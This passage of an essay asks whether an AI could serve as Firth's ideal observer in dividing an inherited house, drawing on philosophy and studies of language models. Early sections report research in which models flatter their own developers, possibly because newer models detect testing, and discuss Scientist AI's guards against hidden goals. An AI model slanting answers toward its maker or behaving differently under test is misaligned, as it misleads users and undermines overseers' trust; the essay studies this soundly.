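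Some scandals are worse than others, and some models are more favourable in general, so Finke and Casper used a statistical model to allow for both. Roughly, they measured the extra favour a company's models showed that company. Suppose favourability is scored from 0 to 1, and a company's models average 0.60 on its own scandals and 0.50 on other companies' scandals. If other companies' models average 0.45 and 0.50 on the same two groups of stories, the company's models have shown about 0.15 of extra favour, since 0.10 − (−0.05) = 0.15.

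The estimate was 0.15 for xAI's models, 0.08 for DeepSeek's, 0.05 for Anthropic's and 0.04 for OpenAI's. The study found no evidence of a leaning in models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. In one example, xAI's Grok 4.3 read about Grok consulting Elon Musk's posts before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. When asked how the user should change their behaviour towards xAI, it answered "No changes needed" and praised the company's transparency.

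Most of these effects are small, and a user would be unlikely to notice them in one conversation. The newest models leaned least at all four companies where the researchers found a leaning. Companies may be fixing the problem, newer models may be better at noticing when they are being tested, or the pattern may mean nothing. *Value Leakage* (2026) also reports results that simple loyalty doesn't explain. In one experiment, models read a social media post that tagged an AI company, then estimated the chance that language models would lead to human-level general AI by 2035. Tagging OpenAI didn't change the estimates of two OpenAI models, and tagging Google made Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro about 3.9 per cent less optimistic.

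Finke and Casper consider three explanations for the leaning. A company might have intended it, or might have caused it accidentally, for example by training a model on its employees' writing. A model might also have developed the tendency itself because protecting the company's reputation helps to protect the model. Only the last explanation involves anything like self-interest in the AI, but all three would lead the model to favour "the company that made me", a property as particular as the aunt's "my goddaughter". If a desire lies behind this favouritism, the model directly fails Firth's definition.

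No AI company has a claim on the siblings' house, so this leaning would rarely affect the division. It could matter if the siblings asked the AI whether to consult a solicitor instead, although the experiments didn't test that.

### Biases that need no stake

An AI can also be biased in ways that have nothing to do with who benefits. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung et al., 2025) compared the answers of several models with those of human participants. When a dilemma set self-interest against the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did. But in dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule for a better result, the models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for doing nothing, than people did.

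Most of the models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question, so rewording a dilemma could reverse their advice. Both biases appeared again when Cheung and colleagues used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. They compared models with and without the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and that training seemed to be the likely source of the biases. The two biases are easy to confuse, because a model that always says "no" will appear to favour inaction if every question asks whether to act. *OMIT the Action* (2026) therefore aims to measure omission bias independently of how a question is framed.

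In the siblings' case, leaving the will alone means doing nothing. An AI with a strong omission bias might therefore recommend 150,000 each and deprive the carer of 30,000 earned by nursing. If it also tended to say "no", it might reject a larger share for the carer when asked "Should we depart from the will?" and reject the equal split when asked "Should we keep to the will?"

Neither bias conflicts with Firth's definition of disinterest, because "being an omission" is a general property and the AI would treat the siblings the same way if they exchanged places. The same is true of some AI judges' preference for whichever option comes first or last in a list, which *UDA* also describes. The siblings can detect an order effect by submitting their accounts in both orders, and a preference for "no" by asking the question both ways. Omission bias is harder to detect from the AI's answers alone,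 because it can produce the same figure every time. It belongs under wrong weights in the sum used earlier to break down a judge's error, as would any mistaken values the AI had learned. A failure to notice morally important facts would count as ignorance.

### A design that aims at disinterest

Some researchers think present training methods are likely to produce AI systems with hidden goals, and have proposed building AI differently. The best-known design is Scientist AI, from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes a system that generates theories about the world and uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. It would have no persistent goals and no awareness of its own situation.

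The 2026 paper calls the system's central part, the Predictor, "disinterested", meaning that its designers have given it no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. Two features of its training are supposed to achieve this:

- Before training, software labels most of what people have written as a record that somebody said something. "The carer wrote that the parent promised her the house" goes in as a fact about what she wrote, and the Predictor must estimate separately whether the parent made the promise. It should therefore learn to explain human claims and goals without adopting them.
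- Training rewards the Predictor only for fitting a fixed set of data. It never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody uses it, such as a user being pleased. This removes one of the main incentives for sycophancy.

A Predictor could still acquire a hidden goal by accident, and the main theorem of Bengio and colleagues addresses this possibility. In simplified form, it states that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

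Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any one level of training error when Predictors are picked at random, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards such coordination. The paper proves the inequality, but its claim that both numbers are small rests on assumptions that engineers would have to check in a real system. It also lists requirements for the labelling step but doesn't give a finished method.

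Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Predictor might contain a goal-seeking process that produces sensible explanations while distorting a few important answers, and that asking it to explain its reasoning in words would only partly solve this. They also note that somebody could choose slanted data or use an honest Predictor for a bad purpose, and that the theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

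The software around the Predictor could also reintroduce a stake. Suppose the siblings ask whether they will settle, and either answer would be self-fulfilling. If the system forecasts agreement, they will relax and agree, and if it forecasts a lawsuit, they will each hire a solicitor. Both forecasts would be accurate, so the design leaves the choice between them to the surrounding software, which must follow criteria that people have written down and can inspect. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which its authors regard as complementary to Scientist AI, also locates the problem in this choice. A company that wrote the criteria could favour the forecast that brought it more business, even if the Predictor had no stake.

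A working Predictor could still help the siblings with the facts, such as by estimating how likely it is that the parent made a promise, or that living rent-free saved the carer 5,000 a year. But on some philosophical views, "180,000 is fair" expresses an attitude and can't be true or false, so the Predictor could estimate only who would say it. Bengio and colleagues add that even if moral claims can be true, the system isn't guaranteed to converge on the moral truth. A Predictor that only estimates probabilities would also lack the normal reactions to six years of nursing that Firth's observer has.

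## Full information and the power to imagine it

Ignorance can mislead a judge as badly as a personal stake can, which is why Firth and Smith both asked for knowledge as well as disinterest. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, imagines wanting to see a man hanged and then learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. (This is not the Loeb who defended Hume.) Someone could have that wish without gaining anything from the hanging or having a grudge against the attorney, so disinterest would not correct it, but learning who the man is would.

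The siblings' AI makes a smaller mistake of the same kind when it doesn't know about the free rent and gives the carer 15,000 too much. But a fact can also fail to affect the verdict even when the judge knows it, so Firth required omnipercipience, the power to imagine every fact vividly and at once.

### Knowing that the nursing took six years

The two siblings and the AI all know that the nursing took six years, and the AI multiplies six by 10,000. It is easy to add similar facts, such as that getting up four times a night for six years means getting up more than 8,700 times. But a judge can read that number as calmly as the number of years and leave the price at 10,000 a year.

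To grasp what the years were like, the judge would have to imagine some of those nights as the carer lived them. In the second year, the carer got up in the dark without knowing whether this would last another month or another ten years. A judge who imagined that might decide 10,000 a year was too little.

Ben-Moshe distinguishes two kinds of sympathy in Smith, imagining oneself in another person's place and imagining being that person. A neighbour who sleeps badly might put herself in the carer's place and conclude that the broken nights were the worst part. But the carer may fall back asleep within minutes and have minded losing touch with friends. To find out how hard the nursing was on the carer, a judge needs to imagine being the carer.

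Imagination could improve the verdict by giving the judge new knowledge, such as how lonely the work was, or by leading the judge to give more weight to what they already knew. Firth listed omnipercipience separately from omniscience, though he thought the two were closely related. Campbell treats omnipercipience as a way of acquiring a certain kind of knowledge. This difference matters for AI because, if Campbell is right, a judge who could get the same knowledge another way wouldn't have to imagine anything.

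### Whether a judge who cares has to imagine

Campbell points out that imagination alone doesn't make anybody kind. A vindictive person who imagined other people's feelings perfectly might only learn how to hurt them more. In most people, imagining a hard life tends to produce concern for whoever is living it, but the concern can continue without the imagining. Campbell likes beetroot chips, and a friend who finds them repulsive sometimes buys them for him. The friend may never have imagined enjoying one, but he buys them because he cares about Campbell and knows that Campbell enjoys them.

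By the same reasoning, a judge who cared equally about both siblings and knew how much each had suffered and gained could divide the house without picturing a single night of the nursing. Firth sometimes wrote as if the observer should visualise every fact, and Campbell sees no use for part of this. Picturing the bricks of the house doesn't seem to help anyone judge, though imagining what the nursing was like might.

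The chips are an easy case, since the friend only has to know that Campbell likes them. A judge dividing the house has to know how bad six years of nursing were compared with, say, losing 30,000. People usually find out such things by imagining them or by asking someone who has been through them. Campbell suggests that a completed neuroscience could eventually supply the information. That may be enough for a hypothetical observer, but the siblings have no such science to consult.

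Imagination may also help a judge notice what matters. Ratajczyk (2023), in *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension*, argues that moral perception involves grasping a situation imaginatively. If so, a judge without imagination might never think to ask whether the carer had been lonely.

Campbell defines his observer as caring about everyone's welfare, and he allows that caring may itself require some imagination. Firth doesn't require his observer to be benevolent, so he can't give up omnipercipience as easily. Without omnipercipience, his observer would have less reason to give a stranger's exhaustion its proper weight.

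### Whether anyone could be fully informed

The best-known objections to full information come from a debate about what is good for a person, not about what is right. According to the theories in question, as Norlin (1995) summarises them, what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the lives open to her, both intellectually and imaginatively. These theories make three assumptions:

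1. One mind can fully understand every life it has to consider.
2. It can then compare those lives.
3. Its preference matters to the actual person, who knows much less.

The first assumption is questionable because some experiences depend on not knowing certain things. The carer's second year was frightening partly because nobody knew when the nursing would end. An observer could feel that fear only by not knowing that it ended in the sixth year, and so wouldn't be omniscient. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the whole approach is unworkable.

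A defender could suppose that the observer goes through the experiences one at a time, forgetting each before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. This seems to help, since people who have lived through a frightening year can usually say that it was bad. But their memories may be inaccurate, because someone who knows how things turned out may remember the fear as milder than it was.

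Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, challenges the second assumption. She asks how anyone could compare a religious life with a secular one, or a life in the arts with one in business, when each would make them a different person. Norlin uses ice cream to explain the problem. Someone who chooses licorice over peach keeps the same tastes, so comparing the two is easy. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of stubborn insensitivity is also choosing which feelings to develop. An adviser who fully appreciated both lives would have to lack a settled personality, and so would have no basis for preferring either.

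Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. In a comment on *Against Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong forum post about Sobel's argument, a reader offers another reply, suggesting that if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others a different one, the two lives may be incomparable.

Rosati also objects to the third assumption. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends what is wrong with them. A fully informed version of her would need empathy to understand how this makes them feel, and might therefore want her to stop. If the woman has no empathy, it isn't clear why she should care what this version of her wants. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants it.

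The philosopher Peter Railton's version of the theory handles the pie better. He asked what the fully informed person would want her actual self to want, and an informed adviser would know that the actual woman hates chocolate. Rosati made the related complaint that these theories identify people with their current motives, although someone's ideals about what kind of person to be may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals can count as part of her motives.

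### Which objections apply to moral judges

The objections to the first two assumptions seem at least as serious for a moral judge. Someone deciding what is good for herself has to imagine several lives she might lead, but the siblings' judge has to imagine the lives of several people, and Firth wanted the judge to imagine them all at once. The judge might need two incompatible temperaments to appreciate both the carer's devotion and the other sibling's resentment.

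The comparison may be easier, though. The judge only has to decide what the nursing entitles the carer to, not which sibling had the better life, and a rough comparison might be enough for that. Some incomparability would be tolerable. If every share for the carer between 160,000 and 170,000 were equally defensible, the siblings could pick one, but a range from 150,000 to 180,000 would leave their original disagreement unresolved.

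Campbell thinks his own observer avoids these objections because it only needs to know how much an experience affects someone's welfare, and doesn't have to take up everyone's perspective. He responds to the philosopher Eric Wiland, who argues that only members of particular groups, such as a marginalised race, can appreciate certain morally relevant facts. Campbell accepts that outsiders may find this extremely difficult but doubts that it is ever impossible. If carers were such a group, a judge who had never nursed anyone would have good reason to ask people who had.

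The objection to the third assumption is much weaker here. Plausibly, what is good for a woman must connect with something she cares about, but her obligations to other people don't seem to depend on this in the same way. The other sibling's indifference to the carer's exhaustion doesn't make an equal split any fairer.

However, Firth faces a similar problem because he relied on his observer being normal. No normal person has vividly imagined every illness and bereavement in history, and anyone who did might be overwhelmed or numb. It would then be unclear why the observer's reaction to the siblings' house should settle what is fair. Firth could reply that the observer keeps its normal dispositions whatever it learns, but this assumes that normal dispositions could survive so much knowledge.

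The demand for vividness also leaves open how the judge should imagine the facts. In 1988 the philosopher David Velleman objected to Brandt's account of the good, arguing that the same facts can affect people differently depending on how they represent them, for example in words or in pictures. Vividness gives a fact more influence over the judge, but not necessarily the right amount. A judge who pictures soiled sheets may feel disgust, and might then put a higher price on the nursing or just want to stop thinking about the case.

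Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments don't apply if "full information" means only what a person is capable of knowing. This requirement is closer to Smith's "well-informed" spectator, and it would suit an adviser. It works less well as a standard of rightness, because the free rent would seem to affect what was fair even if nobody could ever discover it.

### What an AI knows about a case

An AI model has far more general knowledge than most neighbours, including something about inheritance law, the wages of home carers and the usual course of many illnesses. But it has very little information about this particular family, and often all of it comes from the sibling who is typing, who decides what to mention. A neighbour may have noticed the other sibling's car outside the house every Saturday. The AI therefore has to pick out the relevant facts from what it is told and recognise when something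 important is missing.

Researchers have seldom tested either ability. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. They counted 23 that examined how models weigh the morally relevant features of a case, and only three that examined whether models can tell when they need more information. They judged that only one required models to extract the relevant details from a raw stream of information. Nearly all the others used cases in which the researchers had already highlighted those details, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1 per cent.

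This was a survey of other people's tests, so it doesn't show how well models find the relevant features for themselves. For that, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, ran two experiments with six models. They gave each model 12 short cases and asked it to:

- identify the morally relevant features;
- say how important each one was;
- explain why it mattered;
- reach an overall judgment;
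- name any further information that would help.

Members of the public answered the same questions. A separate group of nearly 600 people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each point. The first experiment used published cases, which might have been in the models' training data and which already highlighted the relevant features. For the second, Kilov and colleagues had a model rewrite unpublished stories to remove morally loaded language and hide the relevant features among irrelevant details. A moral philosopher chose the best 12.

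The researchers gave each model a score, β, with the public's answers fixed at zero. The chance that a judge would prefer the model's answer to a member of the public's is then

1 ÷ (1 + e^−β)

A score of 0.33, for example, means a 58 per cent chance. Converting the scores in this way gives the following results for identifying morally relevant features:

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
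| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Four models did better than the public on the published cases and none did worse, but on the new cases three did worse and none did better. Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, and it suggests that the models had benefited from someone else picking out the relevant features. But the differences are modest, and even Claude's answers would have beaten the public's about two times in five.

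The comparison also favoured people, because Kilov and colleagues used the best of several human answers to each case but only the first answer from each model. This can't easily explain why the models did worse in the second experiment, because the researchers selected human answers in both. But it does mean the models were competing with some of the more thoughtful members of the public. The judges may also have responded to style. They rated professional philosophers no higher than the public, which could mean either that philosophers are no better at this task or that the judges couldn't tell that they were. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

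The results for missing information were more encouraging. Four models outperformed the public on the published cases, and Gemini did so on the new ones. But the researchers had asked every model what else it would want to know, and an AI that can list useful questions on request may still give the siblings a figure without asking any. The siblings can reduce this risk by telling it to ask both of them questions before it suggests a division.

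Irrelevant details can also influence a model's verdict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 pleasant, neutral or unpleasant short passages and images that had no bearing on the moral questions that followed. A passage might describe a picnic or a foul smell. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages made a small Llama model over 30 per cent less likely, on average, to choose the right action.

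Part of that effect came from adding any passage at all, since pleasant and neutral ones also made this model choose worse. Compared with neutral passages, unpleasant ones caused an average drop of just over 10 per cent in the worst-affected model. GPT-4.1, the one large model in the study, didn't significantly change its judgments of other people, although unpleasant passages did affect its own choices in the clear-cut cases. A large model might therefore ignore a paragraph about the smell of the drains in the siblings' house, but the siblings would still do better to leave it out.

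### Whether a model trained on text could be omnipercipient

Human beings can't meet Firth's requirement either, so it is more useful to ask whether a language model could come closer to it than a person can. The argument that it could starts from the requirement's purpose, which is to improve judgments. If a model consistently gave six years of broken nights as much weight as a person who had vividly imagined them would, it would have the part of omnipercipience that the siblings need, whether or not it pictured anything.

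Models can also consider more material at once than a person can. Someone who reads the carer's diaries and then the other sibling's letters will have forgotten much of the diaries by the end, while a model can take in both together and refer back to any page. The model has learned from more descriptions of nursing than anyone could read in a lifetime. If Campbell is right that a judge needs to know about people's experiences rather than be able to imagine them, those descriptions might supply much of what the model needs.

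However, the descriptions come only from people who wrote about nursing, and someone who is up four times a night may have no energy to write. Campbell's argument also applies only to a judge who already cares about the people involved. His friend's knowledge about beetroot chips leads to a gift because the friend is fond of him. An AI with the same knowledge and no concern for anyone could describe the carer's nights in moving detail and still treat them as just another quantity to weigh. This leaves open whether imagining an experience properly also requires feeling something.

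The strongest evidence against present models is that their judgments can change when the same facts are presented in a different form. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave dilemmas to six models in three ways. A model either read a plain description, wrote a detailed caption of an image and decided from the caption, or decided directly from the image. The image showed the scene in the style of a video game and included the text of the dilemma.

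In one set of dilemmas, the researchers varied the number of people an action would save and sacrifice. When Llama 3.2 90B read the description, its probability of acting rose from about 0.1 when the action would sacrifice ten people for every one it saved to 0.6 when it would save ten for every one it sacrificed. When it saw the image, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 regardless of the numbers. The models could read the words in the images almost perfectly, so they hadn't just missed the numbers. Most of them also did about as well with captions as with plain descriptions, which suggests that the extra detail didn't cause the difference.

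Showing Llama the scene made an important fact affect its judgment less. An omnipercipient judge would already have imagined the scene from the description, so an image containing the same facts shouldn't change its verdict. Developers may be able to fix this fault, since video-game images are a poor substitute for real perception, and a larger version of another model, Qwen3-VL, was more consistent than a smaller one. For now, a photograph of the sickroom might not help an AI appreciate what the carer did.

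The siblings could run a similar test in words. They could write two accounts of the six years containing exactly the same facts, one in flat, official language and the other with vivid descriptions of the nights. If the AI priced the nursing at 10,000 a year after reading the first account and 13,000 after reading the second, they wouldn't know which price was fairer. But they would know that the AI's figure depended on how well the account was written, so a sibling who wrote well could gain an advantage without having a stronger claim.

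## Whether a moral judge needs sympathy

A judge who vividly imagines six years of nursing will usually feel something for the carer. Firth thought this feeling added nothing to the knowledge and disinterestedness that tend to accompany it, which an ideal observer already has. In the passage Campbell quotes, Firth accepted that a loving and compassionate man may be a better person, but denied that this alone makes him a better moral judge.

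A compassionate neighbour would ask how the carer had slept, and so would know more about those nights than a neighbour who didn't care. If she felt for both siblings, she would also be less likely to favour one of them. Suppose a colder neighbour somehow knew and pictured all the same things, and also had no stake in the case. On Firth's view, she would judge it just as well.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argued that a man unmoved by human happiness and misery would be equally indifferent to virtue and vice. If so, the colder neighbour would know everything about the nursing but have no opinion on whether it deserved anything. Hume doubted that anyone is so cold. He observed that even a very selfish man with nothing to gain would not tread on a stranger's gouty toes as readily as on the pavement.

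Hume also imagined a creature of pure spite, which would approve of whatever made people miserable. He thought that "disinterested malice" probably never occurs in human beings, but the idea is not contradictory. A spiteful judge could know all the facts, imagine them vividly, and want the most painful division of the house, whoever suffered. Firth's definition would count this judge as disinterested, because the wish doesn't depend on any particular person.

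Firth could exclude both the cold judge and the spiteful one because he also required his observer to be normal. This makes his disagreement with Hume smaller than it looks. If Hume was right that a normal person with nothing to gain still has some goodwill towards others, Firth had little need to add compassion to his list. But an AI doesn't start with a human temperament, so one with no stake in the outcome may have no goodwill either.

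Smith gave shared feeling a larger part than Hume did. For Smith, approving of somebody's feeling is the same thing as noticing that one fully shares it. This is a claim about what approval is, whereas Firth was discussing what makes a judge reliable. Arguments about whether a judge needs sympathy often run together four jobs that sympathy might do:

- **Noticing.** Sympathy draws the judge's attention to something that matters, such as the carer's loneliness.
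- **Weighing.** The strength of the feeling tells the judge how much it matters.
- **Approving.** The judge's favourable verdict consists of a shared feeling, or comes from one.
- **Moving to action.** The feeling makes somebody do something about the verdict.

A system without feelings might manage only some of these jobs. Giubilini and Savulescu propose an artificial moral advisor without emotions, and claim that software could take over noticing and weighing. They concede that it cannot replace approval, and their proposal helps with motivation only indirectly.

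### Noticing and weighing

Emotions direct attention before people have time to think. Giubilini and Savulescu give the example of disgust, which probably began as a defence against poisons and parasites and now also alerts people to behaviour they consider wrong. But disgust need not correspond to anything morally relevant. For example, people who are easily disgusted are more likely to condemn homosexuality. Sympathy can mislead in a similar way. If the carer cries while describing the nights and the other sibling calmly lists their own debts, a kind neighbour may notice only the carer's troubles.

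The proposed software would instead check a situation against the user's own moral criteria and point out whatever was relevant. That works if the criteria already cover the relevant feature. But a neighbour who imagines being the carer and feels lonely may discover that loneliness matters in this case without having listed it as a criterion.

A language model may not need a list, because it has learned what people often mention when they write about nursing a parent, such as loneliness. Unusual cases are more worrying, because half of the models that Kilov and colleagues tested were worse than the public at finding the relevant features of new cases. Perhaps the human participants felt something that guided them, though the experiment didn't test this.

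Emotions also provide a rough measure of importance. Giubilini and Savulescu regard them as imperfect substitutes for calculations that people lack the time or ability to do. They can be very poor substitutes, because people react more strongly to rare events that kill many at once than to frequent events that kill a few. In the 1990s, outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, although they caused more illness and death. Software that compared the expected harm from each disease would at least not overlook the familiar ones.

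Hume based morality on feeling, but he didn't trust feeling to weigh things properly, so his judge has to correct for distance. If people must overrule their feelings to weigh things well, a judge without feelings might have an advantage.

The judge still has to get the weights from somewhere. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to the *Enquiry*, Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. Similarly, an AI can count a carer's broken nights and estimate the effect on their health, but at some point it has to assume that exhaustion is bad, and roughly how bad it is compared with losing 30,000.

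An AI can take that assumption from the siblings or from what other people have written, and most of those people know what exhaustion feels like. A system without feelings can therefore weigh moral considerations, provided that creatures with feelings have supplied the weights. But if those people cared too little about daughters who do the nursing, the system may learn to give these daughters too little weight. A human judge might share that attitude but change it after meeting one exhausted daughter. A system without feelings would have no such reaction to set against the weights it had learned.

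### Approving

In his appendix, Hume gave reason and feeling different roles in moral judgment. A judge uses reason to work out what an act will lead to, but prefers some results to others because of feeling. Hume argued that once the judge knows every circumstance, there is nothing left to discover by reason, and the judge's approval or blame comes from feeling.

Hume used ingratitude to argue that reason alone cannot detect a moral wrong. When someone repays kindness with ill will, he argued, the wrong cannot lie in the contrast between the two, because someone who repays an injury with kindness creates the same contrast, and people admire it. He added that a young tree that overshadows and kills its parent stands in the same relation to it as Nero did to the mother he murdered, yet nobody thinks the tree is a criminal.

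A rationalist, who thinks reason alone can discover what is wrong, has a fair answer to the second example. Nero knowingly chose to kill his mother, so his relation to her differed from the tree's relation to its parent. The rationalist can also say that ingratitude is wrong because the benefactor deserved better. Hume would presumably ask how reason discovered what the benefactor deserved, and philosophers still disagree about whether that question has a good answer. If it does, an unfeeling system might reach a real moral verdict by reasoning; otherwise, it would also need some capacity to approve or disapprove.

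Firth's own theory seems to require the observer to have some feeling. Giubilini and Savulescu discuss an objection they attribute to Harrison, that the observer's six traits don't include emotion. They reply that the observer must still react to an act, and that Brandt took this reaction to be a feeling of approval. On Brandt's reading, Firth's observer could lack compassion but would need the capacity to approve. The advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu propose lacks this capacity. They accept that if believing something is right amounts to approving of it, as Hume thought, then the user has to supply the approval.

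Smith described a kind of approval that seems closer to what a machine could manage. A man in a grave mood may approve of a joke and think the company right to laugh, though he doesn't laugh himself. Smith explained that the man has learned from experience which jokes people usually find funny, and recognises this as one of them. A language model has also learned what amuses people and what makes them grateful, so it could report that people who understood the nursing would feel grateful for it.

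An AI is only partly comparable to Adam Smith's man in a grave mood, who approves of a joke without laughing, because the man would have laughed on another day. Smith thought the man's approval still ultimately depended on his capacity to share the amusement. A system that never feels anything can only predict other people's approval.

How much this matters depends on the kind of authority the siblings want the AI to have. A colour-blind greengrocer can sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones with an instrument that people with normal sight have calibrated, and may do it more accurately than a tired assistant who can see red. Similarly, a good prediction of how grateful informed people would be could be excellent evidence of what the carer deserves, even if the AI felt no gratitude itself. Any mistakes in the reactions the AI learned from would affect its predictions, just as bad calibration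 would affect the instrument's readings.

The philosopher Alison Denham gives ideal, empathetic agents constitutive authority, meaning that their responses make up the moral facts. An AI that only predicted these responses would not be one of those agents. McGonigal (2005), in *Moral facts and suitably informed subjects*, argues that Denham's account is unstable because what she says about the agents conflicts with a plausible principle about how people acquire concepts. His criticism concerns her version and does not refute other theories based on sympathy.

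Campbell's benevolent observer is less demanding. It cares about everyone's welfare but otherwise has only the simplest psychology compatible with being informed and rational. If caring mainly means consistently aiming at others' welfare, a machine might care without ever feeling sad. If caring requires feeling, the machine would only behave as though it cared. That is what the philosopher John Haugeland, who complained that computers don't give a damn, would expect.

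### Moving to action

Hume thought that reason, being "cool and disengaged", cannot move anyone to act. It shows people how to get what they want, but feeling makes them want it. He also noticed that people can be convinced that someone was cruel without feeling strongly about it. The Roman historians Suetonius and Tacitus both convince readers that Nero was cruel, but Tacitus makes them far more indignant because he describes the victims vividly, while Suetonius reports the crimes coldly.

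In *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, Rankin (2010) argues that a moral judge should be passionate, because passion provides a motive for acting on the judgment and brings moral decisions within human reach. She starts from Harrison's theory of ideal reactions and points out that it still requires whoever has the ideal reaction to be dispassionate, even though Harrison objected to Firth's dispassionate observer.

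Kant would have rejected the idea that people need sympathy to act well. He described a man whose troubles have extinguished all his sympathy for others, but who still helps them because he sees it as his duty. If such people exist, something other than sympathy can lead a person to act on a moral judgment. Hume's followers usually answer that the man must at least care about doing his duty.

The argument about motivation also applies mainly to whoever has to act. In the siblings' case, the AI only has to produce a figure, which it can do without wanting anything, but the siblings have to divide the money. Giubilini and Savulescu mention people with brain damage that impairs their sympathy, shame and guilt. These people know how they ought to behave but don't do it. The other sibling might likewise agree that the carer deserved an extra 30,000 but never pay it, and the AI couldn't supply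 the guilt that might motivate them to.

Software could help indirectly. Researchers have designed clothing that detects signs of fear in elderly people, then switches on a light or calls the emergency services. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that similar devices could warn people when their emotional state was likely to distort a decision. One study found more aggression between married partners when their blood sugar was low, so a monitor might prompt the siblings to have lunch before discussing the house. In another study, people who received feedback about their brain activity learned to change it in areas related to empathy. Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that research on such training is at an early stage.

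The advisor might also use personal stories or games to encourage compassion. This could help a sibling who accepts the verdict but can't bring themselves to act on it. But a system that is good at making the other sibling feel sorry for the carer could also do so when the carer claims too much.

### Moral judgment in people with little empathy

Hume's unfeeling man may most resemble people with psychopathy, a personality disorder whose features include shallow emotions, little empathy and a readiness to deceive. If moral judgment depends on sympathy, they should be poor moral judges.

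The psychologist James Blair tested this in the 1990s with ten psychopathic patients and ten other patients in British secure hospitals. He told them stories in which children broke rules. Some of the children did something harmful, such as hitting another child, which psychologists call a moral transgression. Others broke a convention, for example by talking in class. Blair asked whether each act was wrong, how serious it was, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Most people, including young children, think a teacher's permission makes talking acceptable but not hitting.

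*Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes how Blair's psychopathic patients had trouble distinguishing moral rules from conventional ones. Blair thought that children normally learn the distinction because another child's distress upsets them, and that psychopathic children don't learn it. Unexpectedly, his patients said that talking in class would be wrong even if the teacher permitted it, rather than that hitting would be fine with permission. Blair suspected that they were trying to show how much they respected rules, since they had an interest in leaving the hospital.

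In a larger study published in 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl told 109 imprisoned offenders that exactly half of the acts on a list belonged in each category, so nobody could do well by condemning everything. The offenders' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they sorted the acts. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers.

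*Psychopaths and blame* gives two reasons for caution. First, telling people how many acts belong in each category makes the task easier. Second, although offenders' overall psychopathy scores made no difference, those who scored higher on the emotional part, which covers traits such as lack of empathy, sorted the acts less accurately. An intelligent person can learn the distinction by noticing how others talk about right and wrong. When that strategy fails, people have to rely on their own judgment, and a lack of feeling may then be a handicap.

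A language model learns largely from patterns in how people talk, and it has far more talk to learn from than any offender has. The study therefore gives some reason to expect that a model could tell moral wrongs from broken conventions without feeling anything. It also suggests that the model might go wrong in cases where other people's words provide little guidance.

Sorting acts into categories is only a small part of moral judgment, so other researchers have used dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports an experiment in which 102 students said whether such an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, more often said they would sacrifice the one person, but they were no more likely to call it acceptable.

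This fits the idea that sympathy motivates people more than it informs them. But the participants were students, not patients or prisoners. They had filled in a questionnaire about themselves, and they only said what they would do. Among offenders, *Rational, emotional, or both?* found no meaningful link between total psychopathy scores and moral decisions, though separate parts of the score were linked to different kinds of decision. A total score can hide such effects if the parts work in opposite directions.

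Knowing what other people condemn is also different from condemning it oneself. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which some American online workers said whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. An AI could easily understand society's standards without having any of its own, and a test that asked only what society thinks wouldn't reveal this.

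Psychopaths are also a poor model of unfeeling AI because they are self-interested. They have little sympathy, but they want money, status or freedom as much as anybody does. A psychopath who cheats a relative out of a house may be acting from self-interest that no sympathy restrains. An AI with neither sympathy nor self-interest would lack that motive. Hume's selfish man avoids stepping on another man's gouty toes because he has a little goodwill and, for the moment, nothing to gain. Nobody has found a human being with no goodwill and nothing to gain, so we can't learn from psychology how such a judge would decide.

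### Rawls on treating separate people as one

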